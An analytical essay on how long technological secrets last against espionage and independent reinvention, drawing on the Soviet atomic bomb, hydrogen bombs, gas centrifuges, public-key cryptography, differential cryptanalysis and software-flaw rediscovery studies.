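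The Americans later gave something away by cutting a single sentence from the Smyth Report, the US government's account of how it had made the bomb. The government released the report, written by the physicist Henry Smyth, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wanted it because thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk. They could discuss anything in the report, but could go to prison for disclosing anything else. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains that officials allowed the basic science and the outline of the big industrial plants to be published because they thought they could not keep them secret anyway.

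The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running. The sentence about it was removed before Princeton University Press published the report as a book in September 1945. The Russian translation follows the Princeton text closely but includes the missing sentence. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, noticed this in 1948 and realised that somebody in the Soviet Union had carefully compared the two editions. Ord infers that the cut alerted Soviet scientists to the importance of the problem. The translation shows that they noticed the cut, but not whether it changed anything they built.

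Ord also thinks the Smyth Report as a whole was of little use to the Soviets, except to confirm what their spies had told them. That may be true of Kurchatov, who saw the stolen papers, but very few others were allowed to see them. The thousands of engineers drafted into the project could read the Smyth Report. Copies spread so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn came across one in a labour camp.

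### Hiroshima and the fact that it works

Until 1945, a government that wanted an atomic bomb had to commit to building one without knowing whether the work would take years or decades, or whether a country at war could afford it, because estimates varied so widely. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought building a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory". Two years later, the MAUD committee estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants eventually cost more than forty times that.

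Ord compares developing the atomic bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government that spends heavily and gives up too soon gets nothing for its money. Once someone succeeds, every other government can learn from that news alone that a bomb is possible and that a large enough effort will produce one.

Soviet behaviour fits this well. In 1943 Stalin approved a small project under Kurchatov, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Kurchatov had thousands of pages of stolen documents to work from by 1944, yet he was writing to Beria to plead for more backing, in a Kurchatov letter that survives in translation. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and wanted a bomb by 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four years of espionage had not persuaded him to do that. (Germany had surrendered three months earlier, which freed people and factories,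 so Hiroshima was not the only reason.)

Once the United States had used the bomb, it could no longer hide that the bomb worked. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, it said nothing, hoping not to provoke the Americans into speeding up their own programme. But on 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and on 23 September President Truman announced the test. He did not explain how the United States had detected it, but according to Burr (2009), the Soviets found out from their spies in the British embassy.

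### Forecasting the end of the monopoly

Truman is said to have believed that the Soviets would never build a bomb, though his advisers did not encourage this belief. In April 1945, three months before the first test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep its position indefinitely. That September, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported that the best-qualified experts thought the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb unaided. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years later.

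| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–1955 | 3 to 6 years late |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 1950–1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–1965, probably the latter | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 | 2 years early |
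| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 3 to 21 years late, or more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | 4 years late |

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin collected most of these forecasts and noticed that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, gave estimates that were up to 16 years too long. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted at a security hearing that this had been a bad guess.

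Part of the explanation is that people thought the hardest part was the one they had done themselves. Physicists thought the secret was the physics, and they respected the Soviet physicists they had met before the war. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought the secret was the industry, and American manufacturers agreed. *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014) describes how Groves telephoned an official of the chemical company DuPont in May 1945 to ask how long the Soviets would need to copy its plutonium plant. The man replied that they would not "live long enough to build one of these things". In 1948 Groves told a magazine that the Soviets would need a decade even if the Americans had sent them the complete blueprints.

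Groves also knew, as most forecasters did not, that the United States and Britain had quietly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. He could hardly ignore this, and the shortage did slow the Soviets, but uranium turned out to be far more plentiful than anyone had thought. Groves seems to have left espionage out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

Gordin argues that nobody allowed for Stalin, who could force a ruined economy to build the bomb regardless of the harm to civilians and could strip factories from Eastern Europe to equip the project. The physicists' forecasts were closer than Groves's, but Gordin denies that they understood the situation better. Industry and uranium slowed the Soviets most, as Groves expected. The physicists had ignored these obstacles, and their forecasts came closer partly because state terror could shorten the delays.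 The forecasts were also vague. Few forecasters specified whether they meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile, and the estimate was still "five years" in 1948, as it had been in 1945.

The CIA made the same mistake about uranium, despite having better evidence. In early 1947 a source in the East German town of Bitterfeld reported that a factory there was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made three to five tons a year. CIA calculations suggested this was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys indicating that the Soviets lacked enough ore for that, and kept their forecast. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that the agency's estimates grew more precise and less accurate over time. The agency repeated its forecast of mid-1953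 for the first Soviet bomb five days before the Soviet test, and again three weeks after it.

Any estimate of how long a secret will last can be unreliable. The people who hold the secret know best how hard the work was for them, but a rival who knows that it can be done, and perhaps how, has a different task.

### How much time the spies saved

The usual estimate is that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said at least 18 months, but added that the Soviets could have broken the monopoly unaided. It reasoned that spies had spared them false starts. The Americans had built three plants to separate uranium, each using a different process, and after the war relied almost entirely on the one whose process Fuchs had worked on. However, the committee had no access to Soviet files and was writing at the height of public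 anger, within weeks of the Rosenbergs' conviction for conspiring to pass on secrets, including those from Greenglass. David Holloway, a historian who later studied the Soviet programme in detail, gives a slightly larger figure, as he thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that espionage saved the Soviets two years, mainly because they learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from the Smyth Report in August 1945. But they lacked the uranium to use this knowledge quickly. A reactor of the American type needed tens of tonnes, and in 1943 Kurchatov had a couple of tonnes. The best American ore was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2%. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is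 about as much time as the lower estimate of what all the spying saved.

The spies may have saved very little time, because Soviet scientists distrusted the stolen results and repeated much of the work to check them. Still, checking an answer is usually quicker than finding it. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, which suggests that Stalin's managers valued the certainty of a design known to work.

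British experience also suggests that industrial capacity limited progress more than knowledge did. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with their government's approval and brought home what they learned. Britain had enough people who knew how to build a bomb, but it had less money and urgency than the Soviet Union and tested its first one in 1952, three years after the Soviets.

If spying saved one or two years, the Soviets would otherwise have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951. That is almost exactly what Bethe and Seitz had predicted, without allowing for spies. The American lead time was four years, and perfect security might have made it five or six, or seven on Holloway's reckoning. (How other countries reached the same results without stealing them, including the chain reaction that several physicists hit on within days of each other, is a matter for the next section.)

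### Was this an unusual case?

The Manhattan Project was arguably unusually easy to penetrate. In the 1930s and 1940s many educated people in the West admired communism, and by one estimate about 150 people at the University of Cambridge belonged to communist cells. The Soviet Union was also an ally. The United States was sending it weapons and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme, and Soviet officers flew stolen documents out from the airfield used for those shipments, calling them "Super Lend-Lease". The Americans even agreed to an open Soviet request for a kilogram of purified uranium, though they deliberately sent an impure sample. A scientist who passed on secrets in 1944 could see this as helping an ally whom the government was already helping.

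The Soviets found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and several spies were disgusted by offers of payment. One informant in Vassiliev's notes, code-named Quantum, did want to be paid, but by November 1943 Moscow had decided that he was unreliable and "swayed only by money". No other power had comparable success against the project. The Joint Committee reported in 1951 that the FBI knew of no successful atomic espionage in the United States since mid-1946, by which time the alliance was over. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FBI did not know about Koval or Seborer either.

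Ord accepts that there is "definitely something to this objection" but guesses that spying will keep working well for those who choose to use it. Other convictions could motivate spies as communism did, such as a belief that technology should be open to everyone, and a company in peacetime will probably find secrets harder to keep than an army laboratory did in wartime. He concludes that an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas within two months to two years.

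The later history of espionage supports the first part of this. The Navy cryptographer John Walker spied for money, long after Soviet communism had lost most of its Western admirers. The range of two months to two years is less certain, because it comes entirely from one case, and whether that case is typical is disputed. A rival with no sympathisers inside the laboratory and no allied government receiving its bulletins might take much longer to obtain the secrets.

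## Independent invention of nuclear technology

Even without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have had an atomic bomb by the early 1950s. The more often separate researchers reach the same result, the sooner rivals would have discovered other nuclear secrets without stealing them.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, sunspots and the telephone. They suggested that such inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the elements they are made from. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal case. He thought many apparent exceptions would have been multiple discoveries if other scientists had not dropped the problem when they read that a competitor had solved it. Of 264 multiple discoveries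 that he studied with Elinor Barber, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. About a fifth of the repeat discoveries came within a year of the first, and about a third came ten or more years after it.

Results that scientists never published show how long a secret can last when nobody guards it or tries to steal it. Henry Cavendish worked out how electrical force weakens with distance in about 1773, and how current depends on voltage in 1781, but published neither result. Charles Coulomb published the first in 1785, about 12 years after Cavendish found it, and Georg Ohm published the second in 1827, after 46 years.

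Critics doubted that the listed multiples were the same discovery. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that they had discovered different parts of it. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had listed different machines under one name. The lists also leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so they can't show what share of secrets a rival would have found.

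Chance alone could produce a similar pattern. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples would be chosen by two people, 61 by three and 368 by nobody. The first two figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 and 51. In this model, the chance that someone else makes the same discovery depends on how many people are searching in the same area, and for nuclear weapons that number has varied enormously.

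### The chain reaction

In London in 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear process which absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain itself and grow into an explosion. He knew of no such process, but he was worried about Germany, so he filed a secret patent, which Britain granted in 1936, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 and mentioned it to a colleague, but did little with it. Nobody else is known to have thought of it in the next four years.

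The missing piece was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which became public in January 1939. Szilard guessed that Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie would realize it could lead to a chain reaction. He meant to ask them both to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team turned down Szilard's request and published in *Nature* in March and April. The second article showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. According to Ord, *The New York Times* ran a story a week later on the possibility of huge explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

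In the survival formula, the secret's hazard from reinvention was roughly 0.2 a year until 1939, since one person had found it in about five years. Three people then found it in a week, a rate of about 150 a year. Both rates are based on very few events, and all three physicists were reacting to the same news. Still, Szilard's discretion no longer mattered in January 1939, though he was as discreet then as he had been in 1934.

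Fission shows that a discovery does not always come quickly once the evidence is available. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making new elements. That year Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Physicists and chemists took another four years to recognize fission, though the explanation seems obvious now.

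Bomb programmes also missed technical problems. For two years, American scientists overlooked a flaw that would have made their planned uranium bomb fizzle, until British colleagues explained the problem and how to fix it. Soviet physicists worked this out for themselves, while the Germans apparently never did.

### Five hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. American scientists expected it to be a simple upgrade, but they spent most of the 1940s on a design that didn't work. In early 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found a two-stage design that worked, and a test code-named Mike confirmed it in November 1952. Four other countries later tested their own two-stage bombs.

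| Country | First fission test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Time between them | Delay after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
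| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |

These delays measure the time needed for reinvention only if the later countries did the work themselves. France may have had some help. The weapons designer Pierre Billaud later wrote that a British official confirmed in 1967 that the French were on the right track.

The Soviet case is the most important, and American weapons scientists were arguing about it months before the Mike test. Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, last had contact with the American hydrogen bomb work in 1946. Hans Bethe argued that anything Fuchs passed on concerned the old, failed design, and so was useless or misleading. Teller replied that the old and new designs were not so different, and that Fuchs had worked on an idea that later proved crucial. Both men had a political interest in the answer, because a Soviet head start would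 make Oppenheimer and others who had declined to hurry the bomb in the 1940s look negligent.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) argues from released Soviet documents that spying contributed little to the weapon. Fuchs sent Moscow extremely detailed accounts of the American work as it stood in 1946, and the Soviets spent time on the same failed design, but they also developed one of their own, the Sloika. The first trace of the two-stage idea in Soviet archives is a short memo of January 1954 by Yakov Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov, whose title and sketch suggest that they reached the idea by trying to improve the Sloika. Even after building a two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists did not know whether the American one worked on the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have been glad to claim the credit once Sakharov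 became a dissident.

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union may have stolen the idea for its hydrogen bomb from the United States. Lev Feoktistov, one of the Soviet scientists, recalled that nobody on the project could say for certain who had first had the idea, and the same confusion might have arisen if managers had quietly passed on a stolen idea. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, claimed in a book that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos had given the secret away. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians thought their case sketchy but worth investigating. Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos stayed hidden from the public for some seventy years, so another unknown spy is conceivable. Still, the documents show a believable way for the Soviet scientists to have reached the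 idea without a spy, and no document shows a theft.

Fallout is another possible source. A panel that included Bethe and Fermi analysed debris from the first Sloika test, of August 1953. Within a month it had estimated how much uranium the bomb contained and how much of its energy came from fusion, and concluded that it was not a two-stage weapon. Soviet chemists could in principle have learned a good deal from the American Mike test in the same way, and Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in 1990 that they had. A Soviet physics journal translated their article the next year. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, veterans of the Soviet programme, maintained in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996) that Soviet fallout collection had been too poor at the time to yield anything useful.

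Kuhn's objection applies here too. The Soviet Sloika was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it, whereas the American Mike device weighed some 80 tons. But American experts denied that the Sloika was a true hydrogen bomb, because its design could not be scaled up to almost any power. The Soviet Union was therefore either nine months or three years behind the United States, depending on whether the Sloika counts as a hydrogen bomb.

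### A journalist's reconstruction

The public had to wait much longer than the rival states. In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, published a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and told readers he was leaving out one central technical fact. Howard Morland, a young journalist who opposed nuclear weapons, decided to find it. According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*, Morland spent two years talking to former laboratory staff, trying out ideas on physicists who had no secret information, and reading public sources, including children's encyclopedias. He then offered an article to *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine.

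In March 1979 a federal judge blocked Morland's article at the government's request. The government argued that Morland had probably had a classified source, and that his conclusions were secret even if he hadn't. It read the Atomic Energy Act as making information about nuclear weapons "born secret", no matter who worked it out. The government's case weakened when it emerged that it had accidentally released classified material. After a newspaper printed a different account of the same secret, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979.

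The principle had therefore stayed out of print for 28 years, though four other governments had discovered or obtained it within 17 years. Morland's success is weaker evidence of independent invention than it looks, because he knew that the bomb worked and had a quarter of a century of official hints to compare, which a physicist in 1951 did not. He also couldn't test whether he was right. The article doesn't seem to have helped anyone build a bomb. Wellerstein notes that, with the possible exception of Israel, no other country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War.

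The "born secret" rule also caught people who were trying to invent something else. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working for a private company, applied for three patents on using lasers to produce fusion power. Officials informed him that the ideas were classified, since weapons scientists had already had them. Brueckner could argue that his version was independent and perhaps even came first, but secrecy made the claim very hard to check. (Cryptographers have had similar disputes, over work that needs far less equipment.)

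### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next unknown state to build a bomb. In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to test how hard it would be for newcomers to design a bomb. It recruited two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had doctorates but no weapons experience, and told them to use only published information to design a nuclear explosive powerful enough to matter militarily. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

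They worked like the staff of a small country's first bomb project. They had a library and computers. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory experts calculated what the result would have been. They chose the harder of the two wartime types of bomb because they thought the simpler one was too easy to impress anyone. The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged that their design would have produced an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

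Dobson and Selden's work is good evidence that a few competent people could reinvent the design of a first-generation atomic bomb by the mid-1960s, but not that they could have done so in 1942. They knew that the bomb worked, and David Greenglass had described the basic design of the Nagasaki bomb in open court in 1951, with the approval of the Atomic Energy Commission. Experts also gave them reliable results for the experiments they proposed, which must have saved them a lot of time and failed tests.

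Dobson and Selden's experiment did not require them to build or test anything, or to make the fissile material, which is the expensive part. Separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Even a paper design required skill. In the mid-1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became famous for designing an atomic bomb, but Bethe looked at the design and called it worthless.

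### The gas centrifuge

The expensive part of making a uranium bomb is separating the kind of uranium it needs from the much more common kind. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, does this much more cheaply. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. Fairly minor improvements, using existing engineering, later made them work. Ord thinks the wartime teams failed mainly because they settled on a basic layout too early.

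A group of German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union solved the centrifuge problem after the war. One of them, Gernot Zippe, had never seen a centrifuge before his captors put him to work on one. The Soviets let him go home in 1956. At a meeting in the Netherlands the next year, he found that his machine was better than anything on display. American officials interviewed him, and in 1958 they brought him to the University of Virginia to repeat his Soviet work from memory.

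Zippe's results alarmed the Atomic Energy Commission, which asked Union Carbide how long other countries would need to make bomb-grade uranium with gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces the answers. Union Carbide's revised 1964 study estimated the time both with and without knowledge of American developments, a rare official attempt to estimate how long secrecy would delay other countries.

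| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate without American knowledge | 1964 estimate with American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

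Secrecy thus delayed any country with some industry by an estimated two or three years, and even that may be too high. Starting from the Soviet design, a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people learned within 15 months to make every component and to run a group of connected centrifuges. The comparison is loose because the team wasn't building a full plant.

*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) shows that the officials behind the 1960 agreement between the United States and three European allies to keep centrifuge research secret doubted that secrecy would hold. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that controlling the secret might be almost entirely impossible but that "it is worth trying". British experts pointed out that enough was already public for others to build inefficient machines that would still enrich uranium for a bomb. Then the negotiations leaked,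 and a front-page story in *The New York Times* in October 1960 helped spread the idea that centrifuges were worth pursuing. Zippe's final report on his Virginia work had already come out unclassified that July. The head of Iraq's later centrifuge programme says he got his copy from an Italian on the original mailing list.

At the end of 1966, only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. Even if 495 people always knew the secret, it would have about an 80% chance of lasting a century at Grimes's lowest leak rate. That calculation leaves out the Soviets, the Europeans and anyone who could work from Zippe's report.

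Many countries have developed nuclear technology independently. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 of the 20 as having built enrichment facilities unaided in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), drawing on the same study, reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The teams could be very small. Two engineers started Australia's programme in the 1960s, and it never had more than six researchers in its first three years.

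Montgomery reports in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Kemp found countries developing their own simple centrifuges took two years on average. Pakistan took six, even though the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen plans from the Dutch plant of a European consortium in the mid-1970s. The plans were incomplete, and they were for a more complicated design that the consortium had already abandoned. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine of its own, and might have had a working centrifuge sooner without the stolen plans.

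The teams in these histories were independent only in a limited sense, since many of them could read Zippe's report. They reinvented a centrifuge whose principles were publicly available, which is much easier than what Zippe had done. Secrecy protected the later, faster centrifuges better, and Kemp agrees that controls still slow their spread.

Montgomery regards the episode as a success for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Libya bought Khan's technology and never got a bomb. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies could track the shipments. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them. Kemp would accept most of this but explains it differently. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that most countries stop short because they value their alliances and trade, or have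 no enemy who would justify a bomb. A government still has to know how to run a research programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq failed because they did not.

### What makes reinvention faster

The chain reaction shows how much independent invention depends on published science. In the more than five years before fission became public, the idea occurred to two people, and afterwards almost any leading nuclear physicist could have had it. A secret one step beyond published work is therefore at risk from every new paper in the field, even papers by people who have never heard of the secret.

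Centrifuge builders also benefited from knowing that a centrifuge could work. When centrifuges broke during the Manhattan Project, its engineers reasonably turned to other methods. Union Carbide's engineers knew that Zippe's machine ran, so they had reason to look for their own mistake when theirs broke.

Neither advantage helps a team much without money. Scientists in all five major powers of the Second World War had read about fission, and all five countries started atomic projects, but only the United States finished a bomb before the war ended. The American project spent about $15 million in its first three years, under a badly run committee, and $1.8 billion in the next three.

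A rival can take longer to commit to a project than to complete it, and the holder of the secret has little control over when the rival commits. France tested its first fission bomb in 1960 but still had no hydrogen bomb when China tested one in June 1967. President de Gaulle then asked an official whether France was going to be the only nuclear power without one. France tested its own 14 months after China's test.

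## Ideas that need little equipment: codes, software flaws and mathematics

A government that learned how a hydrogen bomb works still needed reactors, special materials and years of testing to build one, whereas someone who learns of a flaw in a web browser can use it almost at once. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private team that wrote programs to exploit such flaws. The team took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working program. Because a rival doesn't need a factory, such a secret lasts only until someone else discovers or obtains it.

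### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which one had to deliver securely to the other. By the 1960s armed forces were struggling to manage the vast number of keys this required. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key. The receiver makes a matched pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can then use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

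The idea first came to James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British agency that makes and breaks codes. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled that everyone, himself included, had thought secure communication without a shared secret was obviously impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime telephone company report. Its unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear nothing useful, since only the receiver would know what the noise was. Ellis saw that no shared key was needed if the receiver took part in the encryption. One night in bed he wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that in theory they could.

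His proof, which he wrote up in an internal report in January 1970, relied on impossibly large tables of numbers. He left the search for a practical method to colleagues who knew more number theory. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found one, based on the fact that multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

A toy version uses the primes 3 and 5. The receiver publishes their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power (32,768), divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. The receiver raises 8 to the 7th power (2,097,152), divides by 15 and gets a remainder of 2, the original message. The 7 is the private key, and working it out requires knowing the 3 and the 5. Anybody can factor 15, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

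Soon afterwards another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear. He did not write down the simplest version until August 1976, long after he thought of it. Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea that same year. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the method now called RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

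| Step | GCHQ | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared key is needed | January 1970 | April 1976 | 6 years 3 months |
| A working method based on primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| A simple way to agree on a key | August 1976, but thought of earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |

GCHQ needed nearly four years to get from the idea to a working method, and the academics needed one. Ellis could discuss his idea only within a closed community, whereas any mathematician could read Diffie and Hellman's paper and try to improve on it. One comparison can't prove that open research is faster, but the academics also found something GCHQ had missed. In October 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented a public-key method of a different type, which Ellis admitted that nobody in the closed community had anticipated. (It turned out to be weak.)

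GCHQ said nothing about this until December 1997, when it released Ellis's history a few days after his death, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The technique had therefore stayed secret for about six years, but GCHQ's knowledge of it stayed secret for nearly 28. During the last twenty of those years, anyone compiling a list of multiple discoveries would have credited public-key cryptography to the Americans alone. Lists like Merton's probably miss other cases in which the first discoverer worked for a government and kept quiet.

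### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages that its cash machines exchanged with a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole procedure but did not explain the designers' choices. Many people suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages encrypted with it.

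Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, gave the explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He disclosed that by 1974 the team had known a powerful general technique for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the standard to resist it. Publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the technique, so after discussions with the NSA the team kept quiet to preserve a US advantage over other countries. According to the journalist Steven Levy, whose account the digital library SolarSPELL repeats, the NSA asked IBM to keep the secret. Coppersmith had a reason to defend a cipher he had helped to design, but the cipher's resistance to the attack supports his account.

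Differential cryptanalysis was unusually vulnerable to rediscovery, because DES, the cipher it had shaped, was public and many specialists were trying to break it. Outsiders worked out several of the design rules from the cipher's published tables. Yet the technique did not begin to appear in the open literature until 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started work on it the same year. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon.

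No outsider published anything on the technique for fourteen years, and then several researchers reached it within about two years. The rush to the chain reaction after the news of fission was similar but faster. The new cipher FEAL may have prompted the work by giving researchers something to practise on, since den Boer and Murphy both attacked it.

Outsiders were always much more likely to discover this technique themselves than to learn it from a leak. Coppersmith names ten IBM developers, as well as some consultants. Even if the NSA's specialists brought the number of people who knew the technique to 100, the risk of a leak at Grimes's lowest rate would have been about 0.04% a year.

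Ellis's idea, Cocks's method and IBM's technique stayed secret for a combined total of about 26 years before outsiders found them. Three losses in that time imply a hazard of about 12% a year, or a half-life of around six years. But that estimate leaves out anything GCHQ or the NSA discovered in the 1970s that outsiders still haven't found.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A software flaw that the software's maker does not know about is valuable to spies and criminals, who can use it to enter other people's computers. A government that finds one has to choose between keeping it for its own use and telling the maker, who will fix it. The choice depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Software flaws are numerous enough to measure this likelihood, and two American groups tried to do so in 2017, but their answers differed by a factor of two or more.

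Ablon and Bogart, at the research institute RAND, obtained records covering 2002 to 2016 from a private team that searched for software flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris used software makers' records to count how often someone reported a flaw that somebody else had already reported.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | More than 200 | More than 2,600, nearly all high or critical severity |
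| First finder | One private team, which often kept flaws secret | Anyone who reported a flaw to its maker |
| What counted as rediscovery | An outsider found and disclosed the flaw | A different person or group reported the same flaw before the public knew of it |
| Share found again | 5.7% within a year | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android phones |

The RAND result depends heavily on how long the team kept its flaws. Outsiders had found fewer than 1% after 90 days but 40% over the full 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Flaws the team had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers knew them too. (An average life of 6.9 years implies a hazard of about 14% a year, not 5.7%. The longer-run figure comes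 from a survival model fitted to 127 of the exploits, while 5.7% is the median for a stockpile whose owner throws out the known flaws once a year.)

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports higher rates partly because its figures include any two finders of the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart compared one team with everybody else. The finders in *Taking Stock* were also searching the same popular software, often for rewards from its makers. Ablon and Bogart's team may have been searching elsewhere. Ablon and Bogart point out that private teams look for different flaws from those that public researchers report, and use different methods to find them. An automatic testing program, for example, often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading the code.

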